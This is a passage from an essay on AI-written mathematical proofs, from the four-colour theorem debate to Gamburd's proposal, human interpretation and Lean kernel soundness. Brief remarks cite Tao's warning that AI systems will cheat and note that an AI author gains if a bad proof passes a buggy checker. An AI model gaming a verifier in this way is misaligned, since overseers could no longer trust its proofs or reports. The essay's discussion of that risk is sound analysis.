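Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on surveyability, which *Proofs Versus Experiments* connects with Tymoczko's argument, offer one reason for refusing. On this view, a successful computer run is only an experiment. It shows how something turned out, whereas a proof that a person can take in as a whole shows that it had to turn out that way.

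### Four replies

Haken had already considered the problem at a congress in Helsinki in 1978, where he agreed that one can regard a computer run as a physical experiment, and that no experiment can be part of a proof. As Gamburd (2026) describes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Haken responded by separating the proof, a finite sequence of logical steps, from the demonstration that people read. He said the computer could have printed the steps on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" He thus rejected the premise that a proof must be surveyable, and required surveyability only of the demonstration. He added that a person could do the computer's work by hand, though less reliably, in about 3,000 hours for a configuration of the largest size.

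Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) disputed the assumption that traditional proofs contain nothing empirical. Ordinary proofs include calculations, and anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out properly, that whoever did the calculating followed them, and that the reported answer is the one they got. Relying on a computer's calculation requires the same beliefs. If those beliefs make the four-colour theorem empirical, they make much of earlier mathematics empirical too, and the theorem's computer-assisted proof in 1976 changed nothing fundamental.

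This is a good reply to the claim of novelty, but a weaker one to the worry about surveyability. A reader can redo half a page of arithmetic and see why it comes out as it does, but nobody can do that with 1,936 configurations, or even with the 1,482 that remained after Appel and Haken removed the unnecessary ones.

The mathematician Edward Swart (1980) objected to treating a computer's work as an experiment when the same work by hand would count as mathematics. A computer that goes through cases is doing what people do with pencil and paper, and it doesn't get tired. Swart also proposed a category, which Big Think places halfway between a conjecture and a theorem, for results that people have checked as well as they can without reaching the usual degree of assurance. Mathematicians could then wait for more checking instead of rejecting such a result or redefining proof. But more checking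 would move a result out of Swart's category even if nobody understood it any better.

Tyler Burge argued in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) that relying on a computer for a proof doesn't have to make a person's knowledge of the theorem empirical. Knowledge is a priori when its justification doesn't depend on experience of the world. A reader needs eyesight to read a proof and memory to keep hold of the earlier steps, but these only give access to the reasons for believing the theorem and aren't among those reasons, so the knowledge can still be a priori. Burge thought the same can hold when a person learns a theorem from someone else. In his view, people are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have grounds for doubt, and this entitlement can extend to a computer's output.

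The condition about grounds for doubt is hard for AI-written proofs to meet. Tao's warning that AI systems will cheat is a ground for doubt, and so are past faults in kernels. A person who settles those doubts by running a second checker is relying on empirical evidence about how programs behave. Burge's argument therefore works better for Appel and Haken's readers than for anyone deciding whether to believe the Riemann files.

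Tymoczko was probably right that belief in a machine-checked theorem rests partly on empirical evidence, but this is a weak reason to deny that it has a proof. Errors in surveyable proofs can also go unnoticed for years. Appel and Haken recount that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem less than a year after Arthur Cayley raised the problem in 1878. Mathematicians could read all of it, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in print. Georges Gonthier's formal version of a later computer proof removed most of the remaining doubt about the programs, although nobody can survey that version either.

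The rest of the strong claim is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". Haken could call the unread steps the proof, and Tymoczko could call that a new use of the word, while both agreed on how much to trust the steps. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall made a complaint that is harder to answer, because a better checker doesn't address it. According to Harris, Bonsall regarded "our own personal understanding" as the essential element of a proof, and thought that nobody could achieve it if part of the argument was hidden in a box.

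### What mathematicians do with a proof after reading it

In 1979 Lipton published "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis. They attacked program verification, the attempt to prove that a computer program meets its specification, but began with an account of why people believe theorems.

For De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, a written proof is only the start. The author explains it to colleagues, who look for holes, and referees read it. If the result is interesting, other mathematicians restate it, simplify the argument, generalise it and use it in their own work, and they tend to find mistakes along the way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that verifications of programs would never go through this process, because they are long and dull and nobody would want to tell a colleague about one. They therefore saw little reason for confidence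 in a machine that printed "VERIFIED" after a long run.

This is no longer a good argument about correctness. A small kernel that many people have examined can provide assurance that a proof is correct without anyone discussing it, and people studied Voevodsky's false lemma in seminars for years without noticing the error. But the social process also improves a proof. People who retell it leave out unnecessary steps or notice connections, so later readers get a shorter and more useful argument. A kernel doesn't improve proofs in this way, and nobody can retell a proof of 17 million lines in conversation.

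The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the purpose of mathematicians' work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems are one way to do that. In a line that Gamburd quotes, he attributed the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem to "a continuing desire for human understanding", which knowing that the theorem was true did not satisfy.

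Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote up correct proofs in the usual style, but within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He had assumed they wanted answers, but found that they wanted to understand how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time on lectures and notes that gave others the background they needed, and that field grew.

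The case supports Thurston's view of what mathematicians value, but it complicates any rule based on that view. No machine was involved, and Thurston understood every proof. The field still emptied because he had not passed on enough of that understanding.

Thurston also noticed that experts believed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was basically right because they understood its main ideas, long before anyone had checked the details. They were right, but the version they believed in had a gap that took a year to repair. Understanding the ideas helped them judge whether the approach would succeed, but it was a poor guide to whether the proof was complete.

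### Theorems that add little to mathematics

When Thurston was writing, theorems and understanding nearly always came together. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), argues that AI has separated them. He describes an unwritten honour code that gives mathematicians credit for theorems and almost none for definitions or explanations. The code worked because a person could rarely prove a hard conjecture without inventing a new concept. Bessis became known for solving a conjecture about certain groups of symmetries, but he thinks his better work was the definition that made the solution possible, which appeared in an earlier preprint he never submitted to a journal. Under the code, a system that proves a theorem gets the credit even if it doesn't produce the kind of new concept the credit was meant to reward.

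Bessis's main claim is that an unintelligible proof, even a correct one, is not "accretive", meaning that it adds nothing other mathematicians can build on. His example is the formal proof by Math, Inc. of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The company's code proved the theorems but lacked the clean, general definitions that would let people reuse its parts. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who works with Lean, uses the term "canonization" for the missing work of turning a one-off formal proof into general, coherent library mathematics. A group had been formalizing the same results for years. Bessis writes that once the company had claimed the prize of being first, no reward was left for anyone who cleaned up the code.

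An unread formal proof still adds something, because once somebody has proved a theorem in Lean, any later proof can cite it, whatever the code looks like. Bessis allows that such proofs may have "significant residual value", and expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer and a layer of results known to be correct that no human has understood. He also makes an exception for applications. If an enormous computation about plasma brought fusion power closer, he would want people to use it even if nobody understood the mathematics for another century or two, though he says he wouldn't take the same view of the Riemann Hypothesis.

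He also imagined that case in his "nuclear scenario", in which an AI company spends a few billion dollars on the Riemann Hypothesis and produces a two-million-line Lean proof, and mathematicians who complain that it is unintelligible look like sore losers. One mathematician working with Claude produced the real proof before the end of the year, and it was more than eight times as long.

François Charton of AxiomMath thinks that Lean can support translation in both directions, so that software can turn a formal proof back into lemmas and sketches that a mathematician can work with (Physics World, *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). If he is right, a proof's unintelligibility is temporary. This weakens Bessis's pessimism, but mathematicians still have to decide what to do with such proofs in the meantime.

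### Gamburd's proposal to withhold acceptance

Gamburd wants mathematicians to refuse to count a result as mathematics until somebody understands it and can explain to others why it is true. He completed his essay on September 20, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody had read that proof yet, but he presumed it was readable. He expected proofs that nobody could read to follow soon.

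His argument depends on Haken's distinction, except that he calls the unread steps a certificate. A demonstration shows someone why a statement is true, while a certificate only makes it certain. For about three centuries, apart from a few contested cases, mathematicians could get certainty only through demonstration, so they did not have to choose between the two, as they do now. Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, but the people who believe it cannot understand it and rely on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. He compares such statements to medieval articles of faith. Mathematics was the Enlightenment's best example of knowledge that does not depend on authority, and in his view it stops being one when a journal publishes such a result, it wins a prize and other mathematicians build on it.

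He responds to the point that mathematicians already rely on proofs they haven't read by comparing that trust to a promissory note. Anyone with the training could ask to see the demonstration, he says, but an unreadable proof has no demonstration to show.

The comparison with faith goes too far. Gamburd names the Lean checker and the company that owns the AI system as the new authorities, but the code for the Navier–Stokes proof is public and outsiders can run the check themselves. He mentions that somebody reported doing so within ten days. A medieval believer could not repeat a revelation to check it. Gamburd's point about explanation still holds, since nobody would learn why the theorem is true by repeating the check.

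Gamburd concedes that the certificate settles whether a statement is true. By acceptance he means only deciding whether the statement "is yet mathematics". Most of what he wants is therefore compatible with the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement on the Riemann proof, in which they said they were confident that the proof was correct and looked forward to an explanation.

Others have proposed similar rules. In a lecture text he posted in August, Tao argued that mathematicians should consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification, and that a result should not be published if its authors cannot give "a clear, expert-level talk" about it. The computer scientist Daniel Spielman finds it hard to consider something solved if no person has understood it. René Thom, a Fields medallist, went much further. In 1994 he called it unethical for researchers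 to use a result whose proof they do not understand, except to disprove it, a rule that would forbid much ordinary mathematics.

Gamburd also sees acceptance as the one thing that AI companies want from mathematicians and cannot produce themselves. He wants the profession to cooperate with companies that respect its norms and refuse the others. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a milder approach, rewarding people who explain theorems that AI has already proved. He withdrew the idea within hours, having concluded that mathematicians know how to agree on whether a proof is right but have few ways to agree on who has explained something well. Gamburd takes this as a reason to use acceptance as leverage, but it is also a problem for him, because his own rule requires agreement about explanations.

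### Who would have to understand, and how much

Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. Of the recent accounts Harris lists in Boston Review, one equates understanding with reconstructing the plan behind the proof, and another with having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning. Anyone who has read a page about the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof can reconstruct its plan, and so understands it on the first account, but nobody understands it on the second, because nobody could carry out 200 terabytes of reasoning.

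Tao's test is easier to apply, since a department can invite someone to speak and judge the talk, but it is lenient. Haken's lecture at Yale would presumably have passed it in 1976, although nobody had surveyed the proof. More than twenty years later, Robin Thomas wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was still "not yet fully understood". Thomas was in a good position to judge, because he and three colleagues had produced a new proof, which had only 633 configurations but also needed a computer. They reported that, as far as they knew, no one had verified all of even the supposedly hand-checkable part of the original proof.

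The four-colour theorem would therefore have been acceptable at once by one standard and still unacceptable decades later by another. Requiring full understanding would be unworkable, because even good proofs can leave experts feeling that they have missed the real reason the theorem is true. It would be more reasonable to require a talk where the audience can ask questions, since without questions a speaker could recite an explanation that an AI system had written.

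The number of people who understand a proof also matters. Gamburd's final wording requires one human being who can show the next. Thurston's work on foliations met that condition, and the field still declined. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University came closer to what Gamburd has in mind when he explained the main ideas of his related work with Alpöge on fluids to Tao in a half-hour telephone call, after which at least one more person could pass them on.

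### Results that a strict rule would have held back

The classification of finite simple groups is the hardest case for anyone who wants acceptance to wait. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but a large part, on a class called quasithin groups, remained unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. Mathematicians used the theorem throughout those two decades. In 1994, Morris Hirsch asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof.

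Gamburd defends the classification by saying that at least one person understands each part, and that specialists have spent thirty years rewriting it so that one person might understand the whole proof. This is reasonable, but it changes the rule. If each part only needs one person who understands it, a few hundred specialists could divide up the Riemann proof and satisfy the rule without anyone knowing how the parts fit together. The classification avoids this problem because the people who built it also understood the overall strategy. So the rule would have to require that several people can explain the strategy and that at least one person understands each part.

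Even this version would have delayed acceptance of the classification until 2004. The delay would have been justified on grounds of correctness, since the proof had a real gap. But group theorists would have had to treat many useful results as provisional for twenty years, and the theorem turned out to be true. Many authors made a sensible compromise by stating when their results depended on the classification.

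A strict rule that required an explanation to cover the contents of the certificate would exclude the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof altogether. The policy that the *Annals of Mathematics* adopted after the Kepler review is less strict. Referees still check the human part of a proof, and the computer part must be "surveyable" in a weaker sense than Tymoczko's: an interested reader must be able to confirm without much trouble that the code does essentially what it is claimed to do. Appel and Haken's proof fits this policy fairly well, since people worked out the strategy that reduced the problem to a list of cases. The Riemann proof fits it badly because the only human part to referee is a four-page note.

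### What waiting would cost

How much harm waiting does depends on what mathematicians put off until they understand the proof. Number theorists have written many papers that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and now that a proof exists, they can drop the assumption. If waiting meant that nobody could build on the proof, those results would stay conditional although hardly anyone doubted them, and mathematicians might spend years looking for ways around a hypothesis they already knew to be true. Those papers would lose nothing if mathematicians only held off on calling the subject finished.

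The wait could also last indefinitely, because nothing guarantees that every theorem has an explanation that a person could follow. Gamburd's rule would permanently exclude any theorem without one, and mathematicians might not know for a long time which theorems those were. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and remain unable to explain them. Gamburd replies that he assumes no such thing and asks only that acceptance wait for the explanation. If Doğan is right, the wait for other theorems will be short, and the rule will do little harm.

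Despite these drawbacks, critics can point to the danger that an early announcement stops people from looking for an explanation. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to do so. This is only an anecdote, as is Thurston's, but a graduate student who spends three years explaining a theorem that everyone considers settled is taking a risk with her career.

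Mathematicians can keep that incentive while still believing a theorem and using it. The mathematician Timothy Chow has proposed the term "open exposition problem" for a known result that nobody has yet explained well enough. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, has revived the term, and according to Gamburd he says that every AI-generated proof now begins as one. Under this convention, mathematicians could list the Riemann Hypothesis as proved and its explanation as open, and anyone who found the explanation would have solved a recognised problem.

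## The view that machines should prove and people interpret

Some mathematicians expect solving the open exposition problems to become most of what people do in mathematics. AI systems would find the proofs, proof assistants would check them, and people would work out what the proofs mean.

People who defend this view often combine a forecast with a judgment. The forecast is that mathematics will need human interpreters because machines will be bad at interpreting it. The judgment is that people should interpret mathematics themselves, even if machines could do it better. A better AI model could refute the forecast but not the judgment.

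### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

In a talk at a Stanford symposium in May 2026, Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of the meeting. Generation means finding a line of reasoning that leads to the theorem, verification means confirming that the reasoning is correct, and digestion means turning the proof into something that other people can understand, teach and reuse.

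Generating and verifying a proof both serve to establish whether a statement is true. That question has a definite answer, so a company can train an AI system by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof. Tao called digestion "subjective and human-paced". He also distinguished the explicit goal of writing a paper, presenting the proof, from implicit goals such as relating the result to earlier work, describing any new tools, and commenting on which techniques worked. An AI system trained only for the explicit goal may neglect the others. In Panidapu's example, an AI-written proof gives a deep inequality no more space than an obvious simplification, whereas a mathematician would have stopped to say how useful the inequality was.

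The arrangement works only if a machine verifies each proof before people start to interpret it. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements himself. Small error rates compound in long arguments. If each step is 99 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps in a 1,000-step argument are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

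In July, Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents it as a call for mathematicians to discuss their goals and values. He said mathematicians had never needed a complete list of goals, because the goals used to support one another. A person who solved a hard problem usually understood it better and got to know others working on it. AI can now advance one goal at the expense of others. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he warned four months before the Riemann proof appeared that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result that machines had proved and verified but no human could explain.

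### The case for a new division of labour

Klowden and Tao (2026) develop this argument at length in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. They expect computers to take over more and more of the work of producing verified proofs, while mathematicians give more attention to the "softer" parts of the subject. These include the reasons for pursuing a result or choosing a strategy, the experimental evidence for the result, and the trial and error that led to a working argument.

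They give two reasons why these parts will be harder for AI. No program can check these parts, so there is no simple signal for training. Published papers also focus on successful proofs and contain little about failed attempts, so AI systems have little to learn from.

Klowden and Tao think reliable machine proofs might also let mathematicians speculate more freely. Mathematicians have been wary of speculation because relaxing the standard of proof leads to plenty of bad work. Most reacted badly when Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed a field of "theoretical mathematics". Speculation would do less harm if machines could test it quickly. People might then specialise in proposing results, directing AI systems to prove them, or interpreting the output, although Klowden and Tao want everyone to stay broadly familiar with all three.

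This would bring mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where theory and experiment both count as evidence. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) goes further and treats mathematics as an experimental science that finds interesting patterns and then explains them. On that account, the Riemann proof is like a reliable observation that no theory yet explains.

Klowden and Tao call a proof that needs this sort of attention "odorless". Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking the details. A good argument has a story that lets the reader tell which steps are crucial and which are routine. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could write proofs that pass every check but lack such a story. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, came close to this with its solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,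 a contest for school students. They were formally correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

Klowden and Tao also wrote that deep conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous AI. By November, AI systems had settled several famous problems with much less human direction than usual. This makes it more plausible that machines will do most of the proving, but it is also a reason for caution about any list of things AI cannot do.

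### The work that people would keep

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, considers choosing questions one of the most important jobs for people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) uses the Navier–Stokes proof as an example. He expects the flows it constructs to be highly unphysical and probably unstable, though nobody has shown this yet. Before computers could help, he would have called it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a flow by hand. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but an exceptional set of starting conditions, because that would be a first step towards understanding turbulence. Both questions are about the same equations, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to learn about fluids.

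Judging importance is a related task, which mathematicians could once do without much explicit discussion. Klowden and Tao point out that proofs took so much effort that people worked on problems their colleagues cared about. That restraint disappears when a company can publish 722 papers in a day. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, accepts that AI may help find promising patterns and questions, but argues that it cannot by itself determine what mathematicians should regard as deep or worth understanding.

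Definitions matter because they determine what later mathematicians can see. Klainerman compares Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Checking both arguments with a kernel would show that they are correct, but not that one is more valuable than the other.

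Poor definitions can harm a formal library too. In a discussion in the Lean community's *AI-written mathematical proofs* (2025), the mathematician Joseph Myers worried that an AI system might write 1,000 proofs from awkward definitions, then tidy each proof separately without ever flagging the definitions as the problem. A person building the library by hand would probably get annoyed and fix the definitions.

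Explaining a proof can also be a form of research. Klainerman and his colleagues have a proof about the stability of black holes that is well over 2,000 pages long, spread across many papers, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter, more conceptual one. If an AI system gave him an interesting proof, he would look for its essential ideas and try to develop them into methods that work on other problems. He would welcome this work because finding unifying concepts is the part of mathematics he enjoys most.

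Teaching completes the process. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, report that Tao said all mathematicians have the unspoken goal of getting their work into the canon, the accepted theory that they teach to the next generation. He considered this the most valuable part of the process and the part AI tools are least able to optimise. But Bessis says that expository work still counts against people competing for the best jobs, and he quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

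Another problem with separating interpretation from proof is that people who never prove anything difficult may become poor interpreters. Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine (2025) that his own understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty", and he worries that handing over the rigorous parts of mathematics could weaken researchers' ability to think. Klainerman has a similar concern about doctoral students, who usually start by understanding and extending other people's work and can now ask AI to do much of this for them.

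Granville describes his own experience, which may not be typical, but universities would be unwise to ignore it. They could ask students to prove theorems that machines had already proved, as schools still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. People would then keep proving theorems as training, and the division of labour would apply mainly to new results.

### Litt's library and Chiang's scientists

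Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has imagined an extreme form of this division of labour. He describes a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can lead a visitor to the answer to any question and explain it. Nobody there could ever find a new proof. Litt thinks a mathematician who walked in would be "unbelievably excited" and would immediately ask how to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and their own favourite conjecture, then work until they understood the answers. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, because the job is already to try to understand things.

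Litt's library has guides because he assumes that machines can explain proofs as well as find them. The library therefore doesn't support the forecast that mathematics will need human interpreters. It does support the other claim, that understanding would still be worth the effort if machines had done everything else. But while it shows that a mathematician might enjoy the library, it doesn't show that a university would pay for the visit.

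Some mathematicians would enjoy it less than Litt would. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that truth and beauty are there when you are "zoomed out", but that up close "you just want to win". Panidapu worries that mathematicians are losing the privilege and prestige of solving problems, and says that most people who love mathematics love it for the process and the challenge. A library can offer a reader plenty of challenge, but not the chance to be the first to solve the problems it already answers.

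Ted Chiang described a bleaker arrangement in a very short story in Nature in 2000. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal, written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to it. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans" with greatly increased intelligence, who now do all the important science. They share results in a form that ordinary people cannot receive, and even the best human scientists struggle with the translations. Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting metahuman texts and devices. The editorial defends this work partly on the grounds that humans may find applications that metahumans overlooked, since metahumans have little reason to think about human concerns.

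Litt's visitors understand the answers in the end, but Chiang's scientists mostly do not. The Riemann proof currently looks more like Chiang's story, but people had only just begun to study it when it was released, and it may have an explanation they can follow. Companies build AI systems to answer people's questions, which also favours Litt, because such systems are unlikely to lose interest in people and neglect explanation as the metahumans did.

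### The forecast that AI will interpret mathematics too

Tsimerman thinks AI will soon do everything that the defenders of interpretation want to keep for people. Freiberger and Thomas report that he ended his Fields Medal lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He said he believed that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost". He was already leaving mathematics, at least temporarily, to work on safety at an AI company.

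His main argument is that people have repeatedly been wrong about what AI would never do. As he told Understanding AI, they said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and later that it could solve contest problems but would never do research. Mathematicians now say that it will never build theories. Recent history supports him. Kontorovich notes that in 2023 no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of a gold medal, and in 2025 several systems claimed gold. That year, in a remark Panidapu quotes, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea of a world-class AI mathematician within a year "pure fantasy". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved what the mathematician Noga Alon described as arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs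 followed before the end of the year.

Doğan asked Gamburd why a system that proves so well should be unable to explain, and that question makes Tsimerman's forecast harder to dismiss. Finding a long proof requires some of the skills of a good expositor, such as recognising which lemma is the difficult one or seeing that a method from one area might work in another. The plain-language descriptions that the Fermat agents wrote for one another were far from a textbook, but it would be surprising if AI's ability to explain never improved beyond that.

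Klowden and Tao's point about missing data may not hold for long either. In the Lean discussion, Eric Vergo observed that an AI system working with Lean can record every attempt, error and change of strategy, while people forget things and wipe their blackboards. He saw no reason such records couldn't help an AI system write better proofs and explanations. Tao replied that this matched his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. He found the records of its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow pointed out in the same discussion that a paper recording every wrong turn would be unreadable, so somebody would still have to select from the records.

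The lack of an automatic check is a more serious obstacle. In an essay for Boston Review, Michael Harris quotes the mathematician Marie-France Vignéras, who describes understanding as one direction becoming "more dense, or more luminous". It is hard to train an AI system on an experience like that. A company could instead test whether people who had read an explanation could answer questions about the proof or adapt its method to a new problem, but this would be slow and expensive. A weaker AI model could stand in for the human reader, though an explanation that helped a model might not help a person.

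Klainerman rejects the forecast and calls it irresponsible, especially because it discourages young mathematicians. AI systems improve at objectives people give them, usually by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how far they are from the objective. He asks what loss function could have led to calculus or the theory of evolution. He also objects to treating mathematics as a closed system of established fields with lists of open problems. Famous problems suit AI because people have already formulated the question and developed the relevant concepts.

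This accurately describes AI's best-known successes so far, which answered questions people had already posed. It is less convincing as an argument about what AI can ever do. Newton invented calculus without a loss function, so the lack of one doesn't show that a machine could not have invented it. Klainerman acknowledges that training can produce unexpected abilities, though only within what he calls a prescribed space of possibilities. In October he also wrote that handing theorem proving over entirely to machines was "still far from today's reality", and the Riemann proof appeared the following month.

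Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks mathematicians too often comment on what AI can do now without considering where it is heading. He doesn't conclude that Tsimerman is right. He thinks the evidence so far is consistent with AI reaching a limit and never producing fundamentally new theories, and also with AI producing them as training continues to grow.

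### How well AI systems explain, grade and judge

AI systems are already useful for explaining known mathematics. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he would once have had to read a 500-page textbook to use tools from an unfamiliar area, without knowing whether they would help. AI now directs him to the parts he needs, and he also uses it to review drafts of his papers. Klainerman asks AI to explain papers and check calculations, but he keeps questioning it because a plausible answer may not address the central difficulty. Moradifam says AI systems are increasingly able to compare approaches, diagnose flaws and write fluent explanations. He had suggested testing students' understanding with such tasks, but concedes that AI could now do them instead.

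None of this measures how much a reader learned. Moradifam also warns of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a student mistakes a system's fluent solution for their own understanding. Users may therefore think the explanations are better than they are. Live Science reported that mathematicians at a private meeting in 2025 were amazed by how much OpenAI's model o4-mini sounded like one of them, but a model can sound that way and still be wrong.

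People have often explained the new proofs that AI systems produce. Moradifam reports that in early 2026 two AI systems produced a Lean proof that settled number 728 on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. A person named Sothanaphan then turned it into an ordinary mathematical argument. The OpenAI result from May concerns another Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0, which is faster growth than he conjectured. Mathematicians checked the argument, worked to understand it and presented it to others. Panidapu adds that Will Sawin soon published a refinement with an explicit lower bound.

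These cases are good evidence that people can interpret AI-written proofs and get something new from them. They are weaker evidence that people were needed to interpret them, since a model might have done the same if asked. Both proofs were far shorter than the Riemann proof, and nobody yet knows how well people or machines can explain a proof that long.

Grading is difficult even for experts. In early 2026 a team of 11 mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI systems a week to prove ten lemmas from the team's own unpublished papers. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five correctly and a Google DeepMind system six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. The systems may have solved as many as eight problems between them, but Litt told Scientific American that they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team, said that some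 of the errors were ones that nobody who understood the words would make. For the second round, the organisers planned to pay human mathematicians as anonymous reviewers, so they evidently did not think AI graders could do the job alone. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The quality of AI grading hardly matters for a formal proof, because a kernel checks the proof. An explanation has no such check. Litt says AI systems may cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. If an explanation of the Riemann proof contained such an error, readers would be right to believe the theorem but could misunderstand why it is true. The strongest argument for human interpreters in the near future may be that somebody has to catch these mistakes, though that person would already need to understand a good deal of the proof.

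There is even less evidence on how well AI judges which results matter. Panidapu says there are no official benchmarks for mathematical discovery, and that existing tests use questions that people have already formulated well. AI can at least suggest things worth studying. Moradifam describes a project in which machine learning revealed an unexpected connection between algebraic and geometric properties of knots, which mathematicians then turned into a theorem. But finding a pattern that experts consider surprising is only part of judging which patterns deserve years of work.

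Importance also depends partly on what people want. An AI system might learn to predict very accurately which theorems mathematicians would find interesting, but its predictions would still depend on mathematicians having interests. This gives people a lasting part in the process, although it may be a small one, and they can judge which theorems matter even if they can't prove them.

### Interpreting mathematics when machines can do it better

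If Tsimerman is right and the next few models explain everything better than any professor, the forecast that mathematics needs human interpreters would be false, but people could still have reasons to interpret proofs themselves. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, writes that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, and a machine cannot understand on a person's behalf. Anyone who accepts that goal needs people to read the machine's explanations and think them through. They may not need professional interpreters, though, because people could learn directly from the machine.

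Klowden and Tao use chess to show that people may keep doing something difficult after machines have overtaken them. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best chess engines for decades, but chess is still popular, and players train with engines and use them to revisit old theories and explore new ones. This is good evidence for the general point, but it is less helpful for research mathematics. A chess player only has to beat another person and has a new game to win every time, while a mathematician who wants to prove something first would be competing with the machines.

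Klowden and Tao also consider what would happen if people gave up intellectual work and left it to AI. Human abilities might decline until nobody could monitor, control or even understand the systems people depended on. This is partly a practical argument for staying able to understand mathematics even when machines are better at it, because otherwise people would have no independent way to judge the machines' output.

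They defend human mathematics with an analogy to Copernicus. Astronomers learned that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe, but people still care about it more than about other planets. In the same way, people can care about human understanding without believing that human minds are the best ones. They prefer this analogy to claiming that people have some special quality that AI can never have. The list of such qualities keeps getting shorter, and they compare that claim to the "god of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not yet explained.

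The mathematician Timothy Gowers worries that mathematics could lose the community that keeps it alive. In a blog post quoted by Understanding AI, he imagines a vastly larger literature with no group of experts who share an understanding of any part of it. Almost all of mathematics would resemble the areas that survive only in old papers nobody reads. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this can happen quickly. Litt's guides might prevent it by making each visitor an expert on demand, or make it worse by leaving visitors with no reason to talk to one another.

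## Whether the checking can be trusted

A kernel's approval does not put a theorem beyond doubt, although supporters and critics of unread proofs mostly agree that it shows the theorem to be true. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs, which are faults that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single such fault can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, which announces the company's proof, therefore overstates the case when it describes proof assistants such as Lean as demonstrating correctness "beyond a doubt".

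A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one of these faults. The risk is harder to judge when the author is an AI system that gains something if a bad proof is accepted.

### What the kernel does

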